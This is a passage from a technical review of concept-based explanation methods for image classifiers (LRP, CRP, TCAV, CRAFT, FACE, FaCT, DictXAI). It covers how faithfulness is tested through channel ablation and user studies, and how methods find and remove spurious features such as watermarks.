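These figures support the order of the channels more than the size of their shares. Removing 14 channels reduced the confidence by 85%, but it took 58 channels to make up 85% of the positive relevance. Part of the gap may come from using confidence as the measure. If the correct class has a score of 20 and the only other class with a comparable score has 15, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 99%. Lowering the correct class's score to 13 reduces that probability to 12%, so a 35% cut in the score removes 88% of the confidence.

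Comparing layers tests the sizes of the relevance scores more directly. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which let relevance bypass a layer. One layer carried about 52% of the relevance on average, and removing its channels strongly affected confidence. Another carried about 0.6%, and average confidence was still above 80% after the researchers removed every channel in it.

These experiments compare the ranking only with its own reverse, so almost any ranking that contains some information would pass, including a ranking by activation. Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP against real alternatives on two segmentation networks, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. For 100 random predictions per network, they removed channels in several layers and tracked the logit of the detected box or the average logit over the outlined object. They also ran an insertion test, setting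 every channel in a layer to zero and then restoring the most relevant ones first. The table gives the removal score followed by the insertion score. Both are calculated from the areas under or over the curves, and higher is better.

| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 4.54 / 5.38 | 3.25 / 3.29 | 2.43 / 2.79 | 1.42 / 1.42 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 4.51 / 5.16 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.07 / 2.63 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
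| LRP, z⁺-rule | 4.24 / 4.64 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.89 / 2.49 | 1.23 / 1.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 / 5.27 | 3.79 / 3.91 | 1.81 / 2.37 | 1.11 / 1.25 |
| Gradient | 4.45 / 5.25 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.36 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| Activation | 2.83 / 3.49 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.49 / 2.17 | 0.82 / 1.14 |

Every version of LRP beat activation in both tests on all four networks, probably because activation also counts other objects in the picture. Among the LRP rules, the ε-rule was best at removal on every network, although Grad-CAM beat it on DeepLabV3+. The z⁺-rule was the worst of the three at removal, and even the plain gradient beat it on both segmentation networks. CRP usually applies the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers, so its most common settings are not the best supported.

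The z⁺-rule is more consistent than the ε-rule, under which a channel's share varied roughly two to three times as much between pictures of the same class. Dreyer and colleagues treat this variation as noise and regard the γ-rule as a good compromise. But some of the variation may be correct, since two pictures of a bus can contain different evidence.

### Why a share can differ from the effect of removal

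In the small network with three channels, the output was $f = 2a - b + c = 4$, and the channels had relevance scores of 6, −3 and 1. Removing $a$ lowers the output from 4 to −2, a drop equal to $a$'s relevance score of 6.

Adding a ReLU after $f$ leaves the output at 4 and the relevance of $a$ at 6, but removing $a$ now lowers the output only from 4 to 0. The ReLU also makes the channels interact. Removing $b$ raises the output by 3 (from 4 to 7) when $a$ is present but by only 1 (from 0 to 1) when $a$ is absent, so no single score for $b$ can match both effects.

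Redundancy causes a bigger mismatch. Suppose a score is the larger of two channels, $d$ and $e$, plus a third channel $g$:

$$y = \max(d, e) + g, \qquad d = e = 5, \quad g = 2$$

The score is 7. Removing either $d$ or $e$ alone doesn't change it because the other compensates, but removing both lowers it by 5. If relevance is conserved and $g$ receives 2, then $d$ and $e$ share the remaining 5. At least one of them therefore has substantial relevance, even though removing it alone doesn't change the score.

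Achtibat and colleagues found something similar in a real network, VGG-16, which had classified a picture of a safe partly by its watermark. They set the 20 channels most relevant in the watermark's region to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction but were not decisive, because the network had other evidence for the safe. Whether their relevance was "too high" depends on whether relevance is meant to show which channels contributed to the score or which ones were necessary for the prediction.

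A large fall in confidence can also mislead. The network wasn't trained with 20 channels silenced, so some of the fall may come from unfamiliar activations instead of missing evidence. Replacing activations with realistic ones reduces this problem. In 25 pictures of skin lesions that contained a coloured plaster, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the activations at the plaster with average activations from a picture of plain skin, and the score for one diagnosis fell. Copying plaster activations into 160 other pictures raised the same score. This is good evidence that the plaster affects the diagnosis, but it doesn't verify the share of any one channel because the test changes a whole region at once.

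### The layer where one order is best

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of heatmaps to concepts. They apply to methods that write a picture's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, $uV^{\top}$. C-Deletion sets the weights $u_j$ to zero, starting with the most important concept, and measures the area under the curve of the class score, so lower is better. C-Insertion starts with every weight at zero and restores the concepts, and here a higher area is better. C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts, which makes it a test of the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If $\varphi_j$ is the importance of concept $j$ and $h$ is the rest of the network, it is the correlation

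$$\text{Corr}_S\Big(h(uV^{\top}) - h(u_{\setminus S}V^{\top}),\; \sum_{j \in S} \varphi_j\Big)$$

where $u_{\setminus S}$ is the list of weights with those in the random set $S$ replaced by zero.

For the penultimate layer, they proved which importance methods get the best possible results. The class score there is a linear function of the activations, with class weights $w$ and bias $b$, so

$$y = b + \sum_j u_j\,(v_j \cdot w)$$

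Removing concept $j$ lowers the score by $u_j(v_j \cdot w)$, regardless of which other concepts have already been removed. Deleting concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution is therefore best, since it lowers the score as much as possible after any number of steps. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one concept at a time) and RISE (averaging the output over random masks) all produce this order. All four also maximise C-μFidelity.

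Without the final ReLU, the three channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ contribute 6, −3 and 1. Removing them in the best order, $a$, $c$, $b$, takes the output from 4 to −2, −3 and 0. LRP's basic rule returns these contributions, so it meets the theorem's general condition even though it isn't named in the theorem. The Sobol indices that CRAFT uses are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so they put $b$ before $c$. This gives a worse curve, with the output going from 4 to −2, 1 and 0. TCAV's derivative is 2 for $a$, −1 for $b$ and 1 for $c$, which happens to give the best order here. But in a picture where $a$ is only 0.2, the derivative still puts $a$ first, although $a$ contributes 0.4 and $c$ contributes 1.

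The proof applies only to the penultimate layer because it requires the score to be linear. In the example with redundant channels, the best single channel to remove is $g$, which lowers the score from 7 to 5. The best pair to remove is $d$ and $e$, which lowers it to 2. No order can start with $g$ and also have removed $d$ and $e$ after two steps, so no ranking is best at every step. In a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that the average results of eight importance methods improved towards the end of the network, as one would expect if the layers between the concepts and the output make the rankings worse.

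Even at the penultimate layer, the theorem concerns only how best to rank a given set of concepts, and those concepts may be meaningless. It applies to the approximation $uV^{\top}$, not to the original activations.

### Can the backward pass ignore later layers?

LRP changes the rules of the ordinary backward pass, and critics have argued that its relevance scores may no longer describe the network. *When Explanations Lie* (Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf, 2020) reported that heatmaps from many such methods, including common versions of LRP, barely depended on the weights of later layers. If so, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" would look alike, because the information that separates the classes is in those layers.

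The z⁺-rule shows how this can happen. Its fractions are never negative and add up to 1, so each step is a kind of averaging. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, while the second sends 30% and 70%. Four layers down, the first neuron has 43.3% of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron and 42.5% if it all started at the second, so the starting point makes almost no difference.

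The weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and others is an experimental version of the same criticism. If a heatmap hardly changes when researchers replace the weights of the later layers with random numbers, it can't depend much on what those layers learned.

One response is to choose different rules. The ε-rule allows negative fractions, so a neuron might send 160% of its relevance to one neuron and −60% to another, while its neighbour sends −70% and 170%. The difference between the two starting points then grows 2.3-fold at each layer instead of shrinking. The rule also amplifies noise in the same way, which fits the larger variation that Dreyer and colleagues measured. As a compromise, CRP's usual recipe uses the z⁺-rule only in the convolutional layers, so the shares in the last of those layers keep most of the information about the class. Shares in earlier layers, and the heatmaps themselves,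 go through repeated averaging. Relevance can spread only within a neuron's receptive field, so a map should still show roughly where a channel responded. The fine detail that makes the map look precise is less certain.

In 2023 Alexander Binder and others, including several developers of LRP, also criticised the randomisation test. They pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the activations below them unchanged. A channel with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output under random weights, so a correct explanation should look somewhat similar after randomisation. They also showed that uninformative maps can easily score highly on the test. The test can detect a method that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank other methods.

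In the ablation comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, the z⁺-rule beat activation, a score that ignores later layers, on all four networks. So the z⁺-rule carries some information that activation lacks. That information may partly be the object's location, because L-CRP starts from one box or outline and activation doesn't. A stricter test would rank the channels by relevance computed with randomised later layers, then remove them in that order from the original network. If the output fell as fast as it does with the original ranking, the critics would be right about the shares as well as the maps.

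### Making the concepts reproduce the prediction

For methods that learn concept directions, even a small reconstruction error can matter a lot if it lies in a direction the classifier is sensitive to. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show this in *FACE*. They took pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the network's activations with CRAFT's approximation. The network then recognised only 40% of the pictures of trains.

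FACE adds a second term to the non-negative matrix factorisation that CRAFT uses:

$$\min_{U,V \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UV^{\top})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from the activations. The KL divergence measures how much these probabilities change when the approximate activations replace the original ones, and it is zero if they stay the same. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the reconstruction error.

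Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE on three datasets, using 25 concepts per class. They measured deletion as the area over the accuracy curve, so here higher is better for both deletion and insertion. The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-34 and then MobileNetV2.

| Method | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.484 / 0.346 | 0.908 / 0.916 |
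| CRAFT | 0.240 / 0.400 | 0.752 / 0.646 | 0.932 / 0.886 |
| FACE | 0.220 / 0.221 | 0.891 / 0.882 | 0.969 / 0.974 |

FACE did best on every measure in the table, and its approximations preserved the correct class for all the classes tested with ResNet-34. The theoretical guarantee is weaker, because it relies on a known inequality that limits the total change in the probabilities to $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. For a KL divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66, which would allow a third of the probability to move to other classes.

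Part of FACE's lead over CRAFT may also come from its optimiser or starting values rather than the new term. Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ clearly improves the deletion and insertion scores. But when they checked the KL divergence on ImageNet, the average was 0.302 for every setting from $10^{-25}$, which effectively switches the term off, up to $10^{-5}$. Larger settings made the divergence worse.

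The deletion test has a bias that may also favour FACE. A method that put everything into one concept would get an excellent score, because removing that concept would remove all the evidence at once. FACE concentrates importance on fewer concepts than CRAFT does, which makes its explanations easier to read but the deletion scores harder to compare.

For the class "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted hair and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. That may be true, but their evidence is FACE's own explanation. Changing the hair and the face separately in the pictures would test their conclusion independently.

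The extra computation is modest. One class with 1,500 pictures took about 31 seconds on a single graphics card, so a thousand classes would take roughly nine hours. Users also have to tune $\lambda$, and the best value ranged from $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet to $10^5$ for a four-class face dataset. The current version works only for convolutional networks. Nobody has tested whether the new term makes the concepts harder for people to understand.

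### Building exact sums into the network

A more radical solution is to design the network so that its contributions need no approximation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, start from B-cos networks, an existing design without bias terms. A B-cos neuron has a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length one and computes

$$f(x) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1} = \tilde{w}(x) \cdot x$$

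where $B$ is a fixed setting. The cosine makes the output small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so the neuron multiplies the input by a fixed vector $\tilde{w}(x)$. A stack of such layers is then also a single matrix for that input. Multiplying the matrix entries by the inputs gives contributions that add up exactly to the output, with nothing left over for biases or stabilisers.

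FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder without biases into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and usually 8 to 32 of them can be active at each position. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so no error term bypasses the concepts. Each class score is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is the exact sum of contributions from pixels.

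To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance for eight pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The class score and overall accuracy fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because these removed a small set of concepts that were active in every picture and probably represented the average activation. Removing such concepts damages any prediction, so the collapse was partly an artefact of the test. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the collapse disappeared, but FaCT's ranking still did better than the others.

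Sobol indices also required a lot of computation, with more than 32,000 passes through the network for each picture even at reduced settings. FaCT added less than 0.2 milliseconds per picture and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. Its larger drawback is that it cannot explain a conventional network already in use. The user has to adopt a B-cos network, train an autoencoder for it and accept the combination as the new classifier.

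The contributions are also "exact" only in a limited sense. They are exact for the multiplication that the network performed on a given input, but that multiplication itself depends on the input, so they don't have to match the effect of removing part of the input. The same is true of LRP's scores. For example, a neuron with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.8. The first component of the input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, but removing the second raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

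The names given to concepts can also be wrong even when the relevance scores add up exactly. In a study with 38 volunteers, FaCT's concepts were rated easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network. This suggests that the concepts are easier to name, but it does not test whether the names are right, because the volunteers rated sets of pictures and did not predict how the concepts would respond to new ones.

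### Different tests, different claims

On YOLOv6, the ε-rule did better than the z⁺-rule at removal (1.42 to 1.23) but worse at insertion (1.42 to 1.66). Both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts need not be measurement errors. A faithful explanation must represent the model accurately, but that requirement does not determine what people take the explanation to claim.

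One analysis compares eight tests by how each changes the input, judges the model's response and combines the results. Some tests check whether the scores predict the size of the change in output, some check whether the output depends on the chosen features, and others check whether those features are enough to support it. Any one of three common tests can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. The analysis covers only changes to the input, but the same conflict arises with changes to channels inside the model.

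In the example with redundant channels, suppose one explanation names only $d$ and another names only $g$. Removing $d$ changes nothing, while removing $g$ lowers the score from 7 to 5, so the explanation that names $g$ does better on the removal test. Keeping only $d$ preserves 5 of the 7 points, while keeping only $g$ preserves 2, so the explanation that names $d$ does better on the insertion test. Both results are correct, because the prediction depends on $g$, and $d$ alone is enough to produce most of the score.

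A good removal score for CRP therefore supports the claim that a prediction depends on the top-ranked channels as a group. It gives much less support to a claim about the size of one channel's contribution, such as "this channel supplied 5.8% of the score". A test like C-μFidelity would be better suited to checking that claim, but even then, two methods that divide credit differently between $d$ and $e$ could both be defensible.

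Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the test according to how people will use the explanation. Their example is credit, where US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They reconstruct a selection procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and find that the legal setting justifies some of its choices but does not settle others. For an image classifier, an engineer who plans to delete a faulty channel needs to know what deleting it does. An auditor who wants to know whether the legitimate evidence would have been enough on its own should keep only the channels that carry it.

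### TCAV by the same standards

Because TCAV measures sensitivity to tiny changes, removal tests are a somewhat unfair measure of it. In the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, the gradient still came close to the ε-rule at removal on UNet (4.45 against 4.54) and beat it on DeepLabV3+ (3.66 against 3.25), but it was clearly worse on both detectors. These results concern sensitivity to single channels and don't test concept vectors or TCAV's practice of keeping only the sign of the sensitivity.

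TCAV's concept names are less reliable than its derivatives. When Nicolson and colleagues found a misleading score for "red", the derivative was correct, since moving along the vector would have raised the class score, but the vector was misnamed. A removal test would have confirmed that the direction mattered without detecting the wrong name.

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues provides a kind of evidence for TCAV that the ablation tests lack. The TCAV scores agreed with a separate measure of what each network used. This tested the whole explanation, including the name, but only on four networks and for a concept the researchers had planted themselves.

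## Do these explanations help people find faults in a model?

Researchers can plant a known fault in a network and test whether people who read the explanations find it.

### The black-border study

Achtibat and colleagues used reliance on a thick black border as the fault. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet. For the first, they added the border only to training pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes, so it was a clue to the class. For the second, they added it to every training picture, so it gave no information about the class. All the test pictures had borders. In those shown to participants, cropping out the border lowered the first network's class score by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average, but changed the second network's score by less than 2%.

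The participants were 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. Four of the methods produced a single heatmap for each prediction. The fifth, CRP, showed the four most relevant channels in a late layer, each with its own heatmap, a short label and reference samples chosen by relevance.

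CRP users were right in 89.1% of cases when the border had influenced the prediction and in 72.6% when it had not. Grad-CAM users came second, with 74.9% and 52.6%. Users of integrated gradients scored 53.7% and 49.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives overall accuracy and people's ratings of their own confidence and of the explanation's clarity. SHAP estimates Shapley values for patches of the picture.

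| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

The group that did no better than chance was the most confident. CRP had the lowest clarity rating, though it was practically tied with Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

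Some of CRP's advantage may come from the labels instead of the separate channels. A captioning program called MILAN wrote the labels and the researchers refined some of them, while heatmap users had no labels.

CRP users also raised a false alarm in 27.4% of the cases where the border had no influence. False alarms matter more in practice than in the study, where half the cases were faulty. If a fault affected 50 of 1,000 predictions, users would, at the study's rates, flag about 45 of those 50 and 260 of the 950 sound ones, so only 15% of their warnings would be correct.

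The study's most important limitation is that the participants knew which artefact to look for. Their task was to confirm a suspicion, which is what TCAV is designed for. A TCAV user would have thought to test the border, and could have made the example pictures in minutes. But the study had no TCAV group, so it can't show whether CRP is better than TCAV at this task.

### When nobody names the fault

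In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), including Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, tested TCAV and varied what people knew in advance. They trained classifiers to rely on one of three artefacts: a hospital-style text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on an artefact, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those pictures to the artefact's class.

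In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one of two groups about possible artefacts. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. The others saw explanations from TCAV, from a heatmap method or from a method that finds influential training pictures.

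None of the methods helped people who had not been told about the artefacts. Only TCAV helped those who had been told, and only when the artefact was visible. This is the best evidence that TCAV helps people confirm a fault they already suspect but doesn't help them discover one.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and sound networks on pictures without the artefact, as an engineer who had never seen the artefact might. The methods tested, which did not include CRP, did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network. A CRP explanation of such a picture would probably not reveal the fault either, because a channel that detects hospital tags has little or no relevance when there is no tag. CRP users therefore need a picture that contains the fault, although they don't have to name it.

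### User studies of extracted concepts

Fel and colleagues evaluated CRAFT with a test closer to discovery, in which participants studied pictures with the network's predictions and explanations and tried to work out the rules behind the predictions. They then predicted the network's output for new pictures. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

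| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, people using CRAFT predicted a biased classifier's output with 91–97% accuracy across three sessions, compared with 56–66% without explanations. Removing CRAFT's maps lowered its score from 1.53 to 1.38. On the leaves task, which is hard for non-botanists, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmaps.

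The fox task used a classifier whose errors are hard to understand, and the concept explanations seem to have lowered people's accuracy. People with CRAFT averaged 52% and those with ACE 47%, compared with 60% for people who had no explanation. None of the heatmap methods improved accuracy over having no explanation either.

These results suggest that concepts help most when one visible pattern accounts for most of the network's behaviour. The benchmark did not include TCAV. A TCAV user might well have tested snow on the husky classifier, because a model that recognises wolves by their snowy background is a standard example of this kind of fault. It is much less obvious which concept to test for the foxes.

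Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts were coherent by showing people five crops and asking which one came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With sub-concepts from CRAFT's recursive step, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the improvement for experts was not statistically significant. So people can recognise which crops belong together, but the fox task shows that this does not necessarily help them predict what the network will do.

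### Seeing a fault without objecting to it

A user must also recognise a fault when an explanation shows one. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway was in danger. Each judgement came with five "concept images", other scenes that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared the background of the original picture, this implied that the AI was using the background.

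An instruction video had warned participants that concept images can be too similar, which casts doubt on whether the AI would work on new pictures. Participants rated the AI higher when the concept images preserved the person's distance from the tracks (60.1 out of 100, against 48.5 when distance varied). Direction and action had smaller effects. Ratings should have been lower when the background stayed the same, but they were 55.0, against 53.6 when it varied, and the difference was not statistically significant.

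Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background. When distance varied, people rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same, even though the background was irrelevant and the AI had got distance, the most important feature, wrong.

The AI was simulated, and the participants were not railway or AI experts. They also saw whole scenes. CRP and CRAFT crop or mask their examples, which should make a background concept easier to notice, but Müller and Klausing point out that cropping is difficult when the relevant feature is a relation, such as the distance between a person and a track. The backgrounds in the study also repeated exactly, and real ones would be harder to spot. L-CRP's context score could help because it directly measures reliance on the background.

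### The ImageNet watermark

Achtibat and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted in a standard VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They started with an ordinary heatmap of a picture that the network had correctly classified as a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a faint watermark.

They then added up each channel's relevance within that band, and channel 361 was among the highest. The pictures that most strongly activated the top channels suggested white strokes in general, while those chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters.

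As described earlier, setting the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero showed that the watermark helped the prediction but was not decisive. The researchers then ranked the classes by how relevant channel 361 was to each. "Whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener" were near the top along with "safe", and many of their pictures had similar watermarks. Concept-conditional heatmaps confirmed that the relevance came from the lettering, so the network had learned to use the same shortcut for several classes.

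A user with TCAV would probably not have thought to test whether a watermark influenced the class "safe", let alone "mop". The lettering is so faint that the people who checked the dataset seem to have missed it. TCAV becomes useful once someone has noticed the watermark, because they could paste it into ordinary pictures to make examples for testing all thousand classes. The discovery also depended on an ordinary heatmap, which highlighted the band, and on a person who decided to investigate it. CRP then showed what the network had recognised there and which other classes were affected.

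A different version of VGG-16 relied much more heavily on the wrong evidence for "swimming trunks". In a picture of a man standing in water, the five most relevant channels represented his upper body, skin and hair, and the water. None clearly represented the trunks. Setting the skin channels to zero quickly lowered the network's confidence. A TCAV user could have guessed this fault, since bare skin and water are obvious concepts to test for swimwear.

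The coloured plasters in the skin-lesion pictures are an intermediate case. They appear in a significant fraction of the dataset, so somebody who browsed it might have thought to test them. The plasters made the model more likely to diagnose an ordinary mole, so a plaster beside a melanoma could make the model mistake it for one.

### Suppressing a concept

Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the watermark fault only for the affected classes. Deleting channel 361 would be simpler, but the network also uses it for whiskers and webs, so deleting it could make the network worse at recognising "puma" and "spider web".

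*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes two ways to correct a network. One adds the artefact to training pictures from other classes and fine-tunes the network, so that the artefact no longer predicts the class. The other leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations. If $v$ is a CAV for the artefact, scaled to length one, and $m$ is the average of $v \cdot a$ for clean pictures, it replaces the activations $a$ with

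$$a' = a - (v \cdot a - m)\,v$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the clean average along $v$ is $m = 2.8$, and a watermarked picture has activations $a = (5, 6)$. Then $v \cdot a = 7.8$, which is 5 above the clean average. Subtracting $5v = (3, 4)$ leaves $(2, 2)$, whose value along $v$ is 2.8. Correcting a direction can be more precise than correcting a whole channel, but if whiskers also produce activations along $v$, that signal would be removed too. Like TCAV, this correction requires examples with and without the artefact. CRP can help find the first of these examples.

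Someone also has to decide which concepts to remove. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people make that decision for two kinds of classifier that base their predictions on explicit concepts. For one, they look at ten image patches per concept and mark those that focus on the wrong object. For the other, they read a list of named concepts, including some that the researchers added because they might be spurious. The instructions explain shortcuts using the example of wolves and snow, so these people, like the participants in the border study, know there is something to find.

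*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search instead. It builds a graph of how concepts inside a vision transformer influence one another, finds the concept for a class, and looks for spurious concepts connected to it. It reports finding spurious correlations for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human annotation. It defines a spurious feature as one that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment, so the method depends on a good estimate of what that environment looks like. Someone using TCAV makes the same judgement when choosing what to test.

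### Flagging unusual predictions in disaster imagery

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts to flag individual predictions that may be wrong. It applies the method to drone pictures of a flood, with one network that outlines water and another that detects cars.

For each detected car in the training data, the method adds up every channel's relevance over all positions to get a list with one number per channel. It then sorts these lists into four clusters. One contains white cars, one dark cars, one red ambulances and one a mixture of blurry cars. When the network detects a new car, the method compares that car's list with the nearest cluster and flags the detection if the two differ too much.

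In one case, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. The method flagged the detection as an outlier because the channel for the side windows of white vehicles had much more relevance than is usual for a white car. A TCAV user would be very unlikely to have collected pictures of roof windows before seeing this mistake. Even with such pictures, a class-wide score could have shown that windows matter for "car", which is reasonable, but not that this detection relied on them too much.

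The blurry cluster could also be used to flag new cars on which the network may be less reliable. It covered 11% of the training examples, and its pattern of relevance was almost the opposite of the average car's, with a cosine similarity of −0.98.

Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They show one successful flag but don't report how many mistakes the method catches or how often it flags a correct detection. They did not test it with emergency workers or use its findings to correct the network. The car detector had only 435 training pictures from the flood, so some of its unusual predictions may simply be of cars that were rare in its training pictures.

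### Removing a concept from the training data

Correcting one network leaves the artefact in the dataset, so the next network trained on it can learn the artefact too. DictXAI, the method from Schnake and colleagues, can remove the artefact from the images because its concepts are patterns of pixels.

The method needs a dictionary of patterns $d_j$, which it can learn from unlabelled pictures or an expert can define. It writes each picture $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them by solving

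$$\min_{\alpha} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

This is dictionary learning's usual compromise between accuracy and sparsity, applied to pixels instead of activations. Whatever the patterns miss becomes one extra pattern, so the sum equals the picture exactly and the network's prediction doesn't change. LRP then passes relevance back to the pixels, and one further step divides each pixel's relevance $R_i$ among the patterns that produced it:

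$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j d_{j,i}}{x_i} R_i$$

For example, a picture of three pixels, $(1, 3, 2)$, might consist of one pen stroke, $(1, 1, 0)$, and two units of a watermark, $(0, 1, 1)$. If the pixels have relevance 1, 6 and 2, the stroke receives $1 + 2 = 3$ and the watermark receives $4 + 2 = 6$. Subtracting the watermark leaves the stroke intact, $(1, 1, 0)$, whereas deleting the watermarked pixels would also erase part of the stroke.

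Schnake and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every "6" in the training data and trained five small networks on that data. They then removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark, trained again on the cleaned images, and tested on digits where the watermark no longer indicated a "6". They did this for three watermarks. The table shows how much each method had to remove to reach its best accuracy, and how far DictXAI's best accuracy fell below that of networks trained on clean data.

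| Watermark | Patterns removed, DictXAI | Pixels removed, LRP | DictXAI's gap to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

This means removing about 11, 23 and 4 of the dictionary's 400 patterns. DictXAI had the highest accuracy for all three watermarks. Four other methods, which used patches, waves or wavelets, did not improve on the original network for the stripe or the dotted line.

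The comparison left out CRP and TCAV because their concepts are inside the network, and neither offers a direct way to subtract a concept from a picture. So the results don't show that DictXAI corrects a network better than suppressing a channel or a CAV would. The table also overstates the gaps, because it uses the best removal level for each watermark, measured on the test set itself. The main text describes training new networks from scratch, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the old ones, which would be weaker evidence that cleaning the data protects future networks.

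The experiment also did not test whether the method helps people discover faults. The researchers chose which patterns to remove by using an exact mask of the watermark's location instead of a person's judgment. A TCAV user with the same information would have known what to test. A watermark also suits the method unusually well because it is a fixed pattern laid over the picture, whereas it is hard to see how one could subtract bare skin from a photograph of swimming trunks.

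DictXAI helped reveal a previously unknown fault in a network that classified the QRS complex, part of the heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, as narrow or wide with 95% accuracy. A wide complex can indicate heart disease. Using a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, Schnake and colleagues found that the network mainly detected wide complexes and classified a complex as narrow when it detected no widening. They predicted that noise would hide the widening and make the network more likely to classify complexes as narrow. Moderate noise did so, but extreme noise had the opposite effect. A patient with a wide complex could therefore look normal in a noisy recording from a wearable device.

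A cardiologist using TCAV would certainly have thought to test "wide complex", and would probably have got a high, reassuring score. To find the fault, the cardiologist would also have needed to test "narrow complex" for the "narrow" class and notice that the concept mattered little.
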